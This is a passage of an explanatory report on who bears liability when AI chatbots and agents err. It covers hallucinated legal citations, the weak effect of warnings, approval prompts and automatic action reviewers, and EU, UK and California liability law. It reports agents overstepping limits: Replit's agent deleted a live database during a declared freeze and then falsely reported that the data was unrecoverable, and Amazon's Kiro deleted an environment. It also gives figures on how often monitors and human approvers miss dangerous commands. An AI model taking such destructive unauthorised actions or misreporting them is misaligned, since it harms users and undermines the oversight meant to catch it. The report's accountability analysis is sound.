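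Only 116 of the 587 lawyer entries in the database recorded a professional sanction. Among dollar figures above $1, including awards of the other side's legal fees, the median was $3,000. Some judges considered how the lawyer came to miss the error. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third accepted responsibility but said he had received the filing at the last minute.

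The number of cases now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and thinks hallucinations are not a major problem for the courts overall.

The decline may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin will probably find more decisions from recent months. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, leaving 944 cases from earlier years. But Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in the last days of December 2025, so he has apparently added more than 200 older decisions since then.

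The errors may also be getting harder to detect. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court's observation in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. Those are harder to notice than a case that does not exist.

Warnings did not stop AI errors from appearing in court filings. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the errors persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses on AI, which are much more forceful than a warning in small print. However, the number of lawyers using AI was also growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 per cent of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained no errors, so counts of filings with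 errors cannot show whether warnings made each lawyer more careful.

### Whether warnings change behaviour

Experiments can better test whether a warning changes how far people follow a model's advice, because researchers can show the warning to some people and withhold it from others. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports such an experiment with medical students who were using ChatGPT for diagnosis. The standard notice did not change how far the students followed ChatGPT's advice.

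This result does not rule out a small benefit, and the students may already have known that ChatGPT makes mistakes. But it matches the broader evidence. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of how people respond to AI answers that may be wrong. It concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, although they were among the easiest measures to introduce.

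The review separates scepticism (realising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A warning could make people more sceptical without changing whether they check an answer or rely on it. In one experiment, a measure that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims. Only six of the 18 studies examined verification, which verify clauses require. Nearly all measured reliance, so readers had to infer whether anyone had checked.

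More specific cues worked better. Describing where a system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. Citing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, but explanations sometimes increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because they made an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

Expressions of uncertainty can help too, if they track how likely the model is to be right. In one study, matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. Highlighting the uncertain words in an answer, or stating that there was no data behind it, also changed users' behaviour. Blanchard and colleagues doubt that companies will offer these features. ChatGPT did give Riehl this kind of warning when it told him that it could not open his link.

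Suppose 10 of a model's 100 answers are wrong, and the model marks 6 of the wrong answers and 9 of the right ones as uncertain. A user who checks the 15 marked answers will find 6 errors, or one for every two and a half checks. If all 100 answers carry the same notice instead, the user needs ten checks on average to find each error, because the notice doesn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. But marking only some answers could make the user trust the other 85 too much, and 4 of those are wrong.

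*The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of disclaimers in finance and medicine, raises the possibility that people stop noticing repeated warnings, and that some may take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. If the second effect is real, a warning could increase the reliance it is meant to reduce while still giving the provider something to cite in court.

A provider could test whether its warning prevents any errors among its own users by adapting the experiment in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026). The researchers planted plausible errors in a chatbot's answers during three timed tasks, gave participants a search engine, and logged their actions. They then measured how much of the false information ended up in the finished work. The provider could run the test with and without its warning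 and compare the results.

### The case for keeping the warnings

None of this is a reason to remove the notices. They are true and easy to provide, and they can inform people who don't know that chatbots invent things, as Schwartz said he didn't. Even if most people ignore a notice, it could be worth having for the few who don't.

The warning mostly repeats a duty that professionals already have. According to Vaquill AI, the American Bar Association has advised lawyers that how much they need to check depends on the tool and the task. That is a more workable standard than a clause telling every user to check every answer. Lawyers also have a client, an opponent and a judge who may notice mistakes, while a passenger booking a flight is usually the only person who reads the answer.

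A warning to check a model's answers should count for less in deciding who is to blame. It is good evidence that the user could have known about the risk, but weak evidence that the provider did much to reduce it. Providers can reduce the risk by training models to decline questions they are likely to get wrong, and some have done this much more successfully than others.

### How often models guess

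The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports rates of 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

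A hallucination rate of 59 per cent does not mean that 59 per cent of the model's answers are false. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59 per cent of the other ten, or about six. A second model answers 45 correctly and gives wrong answers to 11 per cent of the other 55, which is also about six. The first model has a much higher hallucination rate, but about 6 per cent of the answers it gives are wrong, compared with 12 per cent for the second.

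The rate is more useful for predicting what happens when a user asks a question and the model does not have the answer. The first model will usually make up an answer in the same confident tone as before. The second will usually respond that it doesn't have the answer, which is a more useful warning than a standing notice.

Legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering still make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17 to 33 per cent. Newer tools may do better, but Hicks describes recent tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points the client did not need to give up. A reader can miss both kinds of error because the cited cases are real.

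### What a full check costs

Suppose a lawyer uses AI to draft a brief with 20 citations. If she takes six minutes to find each case and confirm that it supports the point, checking them takes two hours. She saves time overall only if the AI cut more than two hours from the drafting. If it cut 90 minutes, writing the brief herself would have been half an hour faster. She would then have to check each citation in less than four and a half minutes to save any time.

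A lawyer who writes a brief without AI reads most of the cases as she goes along. If she says an AI tool saved her five hours, but two of those were reading she still has to do to check the brief, the real saving is three. A lawyer who skips the check saves all five hours, but two of them come from not doing part of the job.

Quicker ways of checking catch fewer kinds of mistakes. Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, runs a free service that shows whether a cited case exists. As Hicks says, somebody still has to read the case to see whether it supports the argument. The table uses assumed times of 30 seconds for a lookup, six minutes for a full reading, and two minutes when the tool links straight to the relevant passage.

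| How she checks the 20 citations | Time | If one case is invented | If one real case is misdescribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every case | 2 hours | Found | Found |
| Reads the linked passage for every case | 40 minutes | Found | Usually found |
| Looks up every citation, without reading | 10 minutes | Found | Missed |
| Reads five cases chosen at random | 30 minutes | 25% chance of finding it | 25% chance |
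| Looks up every citation and reads five cases | 40 minutes | Found | 25% chance |

Linking to the relevant passages saves her 80 minutes compared with reading every case, provided the passages give enough context to show what the court decided. It also lets her read the source instead of relying on the model's summary.

Checking a random sample of citations is more likely to reveal a draft with many errors than to catch a single error. If four of 20 citations were wrong, checking five would expose at least one of them 72 per cent of the time, and the user could then check the rest. If only one were wrong, the sample would miss it three times out of four. Sampling therefore suits a long internal memo better than a court filing, where a single invented case can bring a sanction.

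The fines alone give her little reason to do the full check. If her time is worth $300 an hour, two hours cost $600, which is worth spending to avoid a $3,000 fine only if skipping the check carries at least a one-in-five chance of being fined. The ten-minute lookup costs $50, so it is worth doing if that chance is at least one in 60. Her reputation, her licence and the client's case are worth far more than the fine, but they are easier to ignore on a busy afternoon. Making the check quicker will probably improve compliance more than making the warning more prominent.

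For small questions, checking the answer can take as much time as the tool saves. Moffatt wanted to know one rule about one fare. Verifying the chatbot's answer would have meant finding and reading the bereavement page, which was the work the chatbot was supposed to spare customers. If 1,000 passengers each spent five minutes doing that, it would take them about 83 hours in total, while an Air Canada employee could compare the answer with the policy in a few minutes and correct it for everyone.

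## Software agents that ask for approval

Jake Moffatt could at least have checked the chatbot's answer before he paid for his flight. A chatbot only produces text, so nothing happens until a person acts on it. A software agent uses the same kind of model but takes the actions itself. It can run commands on a computer, send email or buy a ticket, using accounts the user has given it access to.

When an agent acts for a user, it changes the evidence after an accident. If a chatbot gives a builder the wrong figure for a beam, he can show people what it told him. If his agent orders the wrong beam, the timber merchant has an order from the builder's account, paid for with his card, and the terms he accepted from the agent's provider may well make him responsible for the order. If a passer-by is injured, he cannot always defend himself by saying that the software did it. California, for example,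 bars the defence that an AI acted on its own.

### Terms for coding agents

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, published in May 2026, compares the terms of nine programming tools from OpenAI, GitHub, Anthropic, Amazon, JetBrains, Cursor, Replit, Sourcegraph and Google. Two researchers separately read 14 documents that were online on 12 February, sorted the clauses by subject, and discussed the ambiguous ones until they agreed.

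The providers generally let users own the code and made them responsible for whatever it did. Replit, whose AI writes and runs software for customers, warned that the AI's code "may be erroneous or incomplete" and accepted no liability for its accuracy.

The indemnities varied more. Replit's covered any loss it suffered from the customer's use and did not mention fault. JetBrains's covered claims about the user's inputs and outputs. Cursor's covered only unauthorised use, breaches of the law or of other people's rights, and content the user had submitted. Suppose an agent writes a web form that leaks a shop's customer records, and those customers sue the maker of the tool. On a literal reading, the shop would owe Replit its losses, but Cursor would first have to show that the claim fell into one of its categories.

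Most of the documents assumed a person was supervising, though their wording was broad enough to cover an agent working alone. Anthropic's terms were more explicit, defining "Actions" to include "software manipulation" and "system interactions" and putting their use at the user's sole risk. The study concludes that the terms treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, however much the agent decided for itself.

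That assumption suits a tool that suggests the next line of code, because the programmer reads the line before accepting it. It is much less suited to an agent that works alone for hours. The study suggests assigning responsibility separately for starting a task, approving a plan, carrying it out and releasing the result. A programmer who approved a plan to tidy up old files would then be responsible for the plan, but not for an agent that went beyond it and deleted a database.

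The study reports preliminary findings, and it examined contracts, not what happens when a provider tries to enforce one. The only Amazon document it included was a 2023 service level agreement for an assistant called CodeWhisperer, so it provides little evidence about Kiro, the Amazon agent in one of the disputes below.

### Terms for personal agents

OpenAI launched Dots, its personal agents, on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". The company extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. ConductAtlas dates the contract terms for Dots to the day after the launch.

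In the version of 13 November, OpenAI makes users responsible for the actions their dots take and the content they share. Users must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing actions and communications. They are also responsible for purchases, and must monitor their accounts and raise any errors with the bank or payment provider.

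The oversight clause lets the user ignore minor actions, such as rescheduling a lunch, and concentrate on important ones, such as a bank transfer. But like the chatbots' verification clauses, it is so vague that almost any loss, such as $900 spent on the wrong television, will make the user's limits or reviews look inadequate.

Another rule applies when a user connects a dot to other services. OpenAI tells users, in capital letters, not to enable an app unless they know and trust the underlying service and have reviewed its terms and privacy policy. Someone who connects ten apps would have 20 documents to read, which would take five hours at 15 minutes each. Hardly anyone will do this. Anthropic similarly tells users, in a clause quoted by ConductAtlas, to make sure that giving Claude access to a service complies with that service's terms. Reading all these documents would not stop an agent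 from making a mistake such as buying the wrong television.

OpenAI gives users some control. They can set rules for what a dot may do alone, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before a dot acts. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a useful dot that notices a price cut on a television the user has already bought and starts a refund request "once you approve".

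### The approval prompt as a verify clause

Before a risky step, many agents show the user what they are about to do and wait for permission. This prompt is a verify clause built into the interface. Users can't overlook it because the work stops until they answer, so it gives much better notice than a sentence in a linked document.

Asking for approval can leave a better record than a chat log does, because an approval log can show the exact command and when the user allowed it. After an accident, the provider could use the log to prove that the user approved the act that did the damage, but the log would not show whether the user had read the command.

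In *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93 per cent of approval prompts, and attributed this to "approval fatigue". By August the share was 97 per cent, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer approves about 99 per cent of the actions it examines, and fatigue can't explain that rate.

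Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code, and partway through each session the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real programmer, but they knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic was also announcing a product that replaces the prompts, so it had an interest in the result. Even so, a real user would have to be several times as alert as these testers for the prompt to be a dependable safeguard.

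Many users no longer see the approval prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and that 62 per cent of users have at some point turned them off or told the tool to stop asking about commands.

People seem to pay more attention when the question is one they can judge. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They probably reject many of those plans because they want the job done differently, not because they have spotted a danger, but the rejections do show that they read the plans. *Accountable Agents* reviews research with a similar finding, that developers inspect and rewrite the code an assistant suggests.

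Anthropic published these figures, so it could hardly call a careless approval unforeseeable under the Michigan test that allowed Steven Iliades's claim to survive. Publishing them and deciding to stop relying on the prompts both count against the suspicion that the company wants its users in breach.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's agent when it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), he had declared a freeze on all changes. SFist (2025) reports that he had also instructed the agent in writing to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

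Lemkin had written his own verify clause, and the agent broke it. The agent never asked for his approval, so he could hardly have been careless in giving it. Yet if the contract treats the agent's actions as the user's own, the deletion counts as his, even though he had forbidden it.

Lemkin's account rests on his posts and screenshots, including messages from the agent describing its own "catastrophic failure" and stating that it had run commands without permission. These messages are weak evidence of what happened, because a model can generate a fluent but wrong explanation. For example, the agent's messages also stated that he could not restore the data, but he then restored it himself.

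Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never be possible. NDTV reports that he offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem. He also said that Replit was separating the databases developers experiment on from live ones, which would protect users who had not declared a freeze.

Lemkin blamed himself for one thing, telling Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it reported that the data was gone. That failure to verify happened after the damage and did not cause it.

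Replit's public position was much more generous than its contract. Under the terms it dated 8 August 2025, a few weeks later, if an executive whose records had vanished had sued Replit, the company could have asked the customer to cover its loss. A company can choose to apologise when a well-known founder complains to a large audience, but a customer without an audience can rely only on the terms.

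### Amazon and Kiro

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI tools had caused at least two outages at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The report is disputed, and GeekWire sets out both sides. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that in December engineers had let Kiro, one of the tools, make changes to a system, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

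Amazon replied that the cause was user error in configuring a role, the set of permissions that determines what a person or program may change. It said the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the other event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

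The access error was a cause, because Kiro could not have deleted the environment if its role had been narrower. The agent's choice may also have been a cause, since an engineer with the same excessive permissions might well have tried a smaller repair first. Gizmodo quotes Amazon calling the episode "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", and objects that although a person could have made this mistake, no person did.

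Amazon responded by requiring a second engineer's review before anyone gets access to live systems. That makes sense if the cause was a misconfigured role, but also if the senior employee was right that nobody had been checking the agent.

The "user" at fault was an Amazon engineer using an Amazon tool. GeekWire points out that the company also sells such tools to its cloud customers. A customer who had the same accident could expect the same explanation, but would have no colleague inside Amazon to give newspapers a different account.

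A second round followed in March, after failures of Amazon's shopping site. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, attributes trouble on the site to "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent had taken from an old wiki. Amazon answered that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI, and that the company's systems had let an engineering team's "user error" spread further than it should have. According to Fortune (2026), CNBC reported that an internal document prepared for a meeting had first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference was removed before the meeting. Someone may have deleted it because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing, and outsiders don't have the Amazon incident records that could show which.

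### Fewer prompts and automatic checks

Companies could keep the prompts but save them for acts that are hard to reverse. In its account of the safeguards for Operator, an earlier agent, OpenAI describes ranking actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse the result, with a mistaken shoe order as a mild example. The testers refused less often as a long session went on, which supports asking less often. But they missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start, so asking less often is probably not enough.

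The alternative is to have another model check the agent's actions. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent can do little damage. An automatic reviewer examined the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to do four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three. At 30 seconds per prompt, a person would need six hours to consider all 720 actions properly, but 90 seconds to consider three.

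Trębacz and colleagues also argue that constant approval prompts make people less safe, because frustrated users give the agent full access. Anthropic's figures on users who turn the prompts off support this argument.

In Anthropic's experiment, its automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only six that it missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, so the human reviewer would have added about half a percentage point. That is a small gain for so many interruptions, though a careful expert might add more.

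Evidence from real use is less clear. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for. But users choose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems. The comparison also relies on another model's grading.

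In the March tests, the automatic check missed about nine of 52 real cases (17 per cent) in which Claude had overstepped. It usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. Anthropic wrote that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

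Automatic checking also weakens the case for blaming the user. When a provider's own model approves a deletion, in a mode the provider made the default, it is hard to argue that the user should have been reading each command. The contracts do not yet reflect this, since the terms for Dots make users responsible for the agent's actions whether or not they were asked to approve them.

### Undo and spending limits

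A reliable undo protects people who approve things without reading them. Lemkin got his data back, and Masad said users could restore a backup with one click. Anthropic's check lets Claude edit files inside a project without review, partly because programmers can see and reverse those edits later. But Lemkin's agent told him that undo wouldn't work, and undo can't recall a leaked file or an email that somebody has already read.

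The main argument for spending limits is that they cap how much a user can lose before noticing a mistake. If an agent can spend at most $100 a week without asking, a user who checks the account every Sunday can lose about $100 to a mistake before noticing it. Without a limit, the user could lose the whole balance. The user also has to set a limit only once, while thinking about the risk, whereas monitoring has to work every week.

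Requiring users to set a spending limit gives them another rule they can break by forgetting. If the provider sets a low default and the user deliberately raises it to $2,000, it is fair to hold the user responsible for that decision. If the default is no limit at all, the provider would be blaming the user for not changing the product's original settings.

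## Laws that limit shifting blame to the user

Providers sometimes improve their rules voluntarily, as OpenAI did when it narrowed its ban on tailored medical advice, but an injured user can't count on that. Legislators in Europe, Britain and the United States have passed or proposed laws that limit when a provider can use a user's mistake to pay less compensation. One way to test these laws is to ask whether, if the beam fell, the provider could still use the skipped engineer's check to pay less to the builder or the passer-by.

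### Software as a product in the European Union

The most far-reaching of these laws is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. It requires a manufacturer to compensate people for injuries and some other damage from a defective product, even if the manufacturer took every care.

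The Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product, and its preamble extends this to AI systems and to programs that people use over the internet. OpenAI has argued in California that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, but that argument should fail in Europe.

The preamble also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. A provider could argue that a wrong load figure is information, like a misprint in an engineering handbook. The builder would reply that the software generated the figure, and that the preamble names AI systems as products. His reply looks better, because chatbots do little except produce text and the provider's reading would leave most of them outside the rules. No court has had the chance to decide.

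Products that reached the market before 9 December stay under the old rules unless the maker later modifies them substantially. An update counts as substantial if product safety rules treat it that way. Where those rules set no threshold, the update must both change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and raise the risk or change the hazard. A provider that described its future updates in that assessment could argue that none of them was substantial, though this would be harder to argue for an entirely new model.

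EU directives take effect through national laws, and some of those are late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. He is about to release an app, and thinks the new rules matter more to small software firms than the EU's AI Act does.

### Contract terms, warnings and foreseeable misuse

Article 15 stops manufacturers from using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to an injured person under the directive. If the beam breaks the builder's leg, the manufacturer could not enforce a liability cap like the one in OpenAI's terms against him, or a clause that cancelled his claim because he had skipped the check.

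According to the preamble, a warning is not enough to make a defective product safe. Reasonably foreseeable use also includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. Steven Iliades, the press operator, might have relied on the first example, and the family of a 16-year-old chatbot user could rely on the second. A warning may protect a maker more in California, judging by the pipe layer's case.

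Warnings still have some effect, because a court must consider the product's instructions and presentation when deciding how much safety people are entitled to expect. A notice that a chatbot makes mistakes may lower that expectation a little, much as Tesla's warnings seem to have influenced the jury in Justine Hsu's case.

Another passage in the preamble describes foreseeable use as including what results from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A provider might argue that breaking its terms is not lawful behaviour. If courts accepted this, a company could reduce its liability by writing longer terms, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on contractual exclusions.

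### The injured person's own fault

The provider's best remaining argument is in Article 13, which lets a court reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's fault contributed to the damage along with the defect. The preamble's example is someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

This makes most technical breaches useless to the provider. If the builder lent his brother his login, that did not contribute to the fall. Skipping the check did, because an engineer would probably have caught the wrong figure, so the dispute would be over whether skipping it was careless. The provider would cite the verify clause as evidence of what a careful user does, and the builder would answer that hardly anyone checks.

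The directive contains no test for choosing between these arguments and no scale for the reduction. National courts must decide both, so one might deduct 10 per cent where another deducts 60. A rule that nearly everyone breaks can therefore still reduce an injured user's compensation, even though the provider can't enforce it as a contract term.

Under the directive, where a defect and a third party's conduct both caused the damage, the third party's share does not reduce what the manufacturer owes. In the Florida example, the provider owed the passer-by only $400,000 of her $1 million loss, because the builder was 60 per cent to blame. Under the directive, it would owe her the full $1 million and could then try to recover $600,000 from the builder under national law. If the builder had no money, the provider would bear that loss.

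Under a rule like this, Tesla would have been liable for all $129 million of the victims' losses found by the Key Largo jury, instead of about $42.6 million. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, which made up most of the actual judgment.

Article 15 protects only the injured person's claim, so it probably does not reach an indemnity. Microsoft could pay the passer-by in full and then recover the whole amount from the builder, including its own 40 per cent share. European consumer law is more likely to prevent this, and Pandit and colleagues consider several chatbot terms potentially unfair under it. But it would not protect a builder who was using the chatbot for his business, because he would not be a consumer.

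### Making the provider count

Michigan's test gives providers an incentive not to measure how many users skip a check. The directive also weakens this incentive. A claimant who has shown that the claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. According to the preamble, this evidence can include documents that the defendant must create by compiling or classifying what it already holds.

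A claimant could ask how often users open the sources a chatbot cites, or how often they refuse an agent's approval prompts. If 97% of users never open a source, the provider will have trouble arguing that the claimant was unusually careless. If the provider fails to produce the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the provider proves otherwise.

The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets, so a provider will surely contest broad requests. Defendants can also ask for evidence. The builder might have to hand over his emails, and they might show that his engineer had offered to look at the figure and he had said no.

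### Losses that the directive leaves out

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. It excludes property that the owner uses only for work, and any data used for work. It also excludes pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from one of those kinds of damage.

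The directive doesn't cover much of what goes wrong with software agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries but not for lost money. It also reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from AI agents with the client. If an agent buys the wrong television, the agent's owner can't claim under the directive. Jason Lemkin could not have used it to claim for his company's deleted database, or Jake Moffatt for his air fare.

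Some members of the European Parliament want a further law on AI liability. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in an October debate the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that people hold its maker liable. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

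Van Sparrentak's comparison fits injuries, but the product liability directive already treats software much like a charger. Her better point is that liability should also cover the testing and development of AI. A manufacturer is not liable under the directive if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service, so the directive may not cover harm during a test. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes recent incidents with AI agents that raised the same issue.

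Kokalari's argument depends on what the AI Act does for people who have already been harmed. The Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI systems, and many of its duties have not yet taken effect.

### Oversight duties in the AI Act

The AI Act's main rules on human supervision apply to "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in education, asylum decisions and criminal proceedings. The European Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, so these rules would usually not cover an ordinary chatbot conversation about a beam.

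For these systems, the Act divides responsibilities between the provider and the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, including when someone misuses it in a reasonably foreseeable way. The provider must enable those people to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

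The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties, which include following the provider's instructions for use. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep any automatic system logs it controls for at least six months.

A legal duty to follow the provider's instructions could help a provider that wants to blame its customer, because a customer who breaks the instructions then breaches the law as well as the contract, and the logs may prove it. Suppose a university uses software to rank 300 applicants, and the instructions require a trained member of staff to read each of the 240 applications it rejects. At five minutes each, that takes 20 hours. If the university allows only one eight-hour day, which leaves two minutes per application, it has probably broken its duty.

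Blaming the university is fairer than blaming the reader, since the university chose the hours. The university could reply that the provider knew customers bought the software to save time, and that nobody can effectively oversee a system whose instructions take 20 hours to follow. Article 14 gives that argument some legal basis. The argument would be stronger if the provider's records showed that most universities did the same.

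Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how the Act divides responsibility. The provider must make awareness of automation bias possible, but the bias arises in the deployer's workplace, where workload and training affect it. They add that this duty would be hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer was biased would require knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, which is unknown for many decisions.

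The Act also requires providers only to enable awareness of automation bias. General warnings do little to change behaviour, so a provider might comply with a training slide that has hardly any effect. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to the latest research on automation bias, and that both providers and deployers be responsible for that bias. A standard could, for example, require the provider to test whether reviewers catch planted errors in the time they normally have.

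There is still time to write such a standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date the high-risk rules start to apply to listed uses such as education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Both dates were postponed, partly because the standards were late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline of 2 August.

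Once the duties apply, they could also help injured people. Under the product liability directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement that protects against the kind of damage that occurred. If a high-risk system injures someone and its design made effective oversight impossible, the claimant could try to use the breach of Article 14 to invoke this presumption.

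### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain has instead removed the duty to supervise self-driving cars. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) defines a "user-in-charge" as someone in the car who is able to control it but is not doing so while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), this person generally commits no offence arising from the way the car drives. According to the explanatory notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, licensed companies will assume liability for the car's driving.

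The user still has some duties. A briefing by the road safety group PACTS (2024) lists roadworthiness, maintenance and taking back control when the car issues a "transition demand", a timed request to take over. The immunity ends when the transition period expires. If that period were ten seconds, a car travelling at 70 miles per hour would cover about 313 metres before the user became responsible for its driving.

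Users can understand this rule, and the car can record whether they followed it. Whether they can follow it depends on how much time they have and what they were doing when the demand came. If the user has fallen asleep, a deadline still leaves the handoff problem that Google's engineers failed to solve.

The Act also protects users who take over. Suppose the car drifts towards a cyclist and signals for the user to take over, and the user does so at once but cannot avoid hitting the cyclist. The user commits no driving offence if the car's earlier driving caused the collision and the user then drove as well as a careful and competent driver could in that position.

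The UK's Automated Vehicles Act should make the rules about where a feature may operate clearer than those in Tesla's manual. The government's authorisation must specify how the user engages and disengages each feature, and the places and circumstances in which it can safely drive itself, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

These protections apply only to features that the government has authorised as self-driving. They would not have protected George McGee, because Autopilot required him to watch the road. They would not have protected Uber's test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, either. A maker could keep its system out of the scheme by continuing to call it driver assistance, and the driver would remain responsible for supervising it.

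The immunity covers only criminal liability. For civil claims, insurers pay other road users first under a 2018 Act and then seek to recover the money, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). An injured cyclist therefore does not have to wait while the company and the user argue over who was responsible.

Parliament passed the Act in 2024, but the section defining the user-in-charge needs a further government order to come into force. Passing the Act therefore did not by itself change anything for drivers.

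### California's ban on blaming the machine

A company that wants to avoid blame for an AI system's mistake can blame the user or the AI, but California has restricted blaming the AI. Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*).

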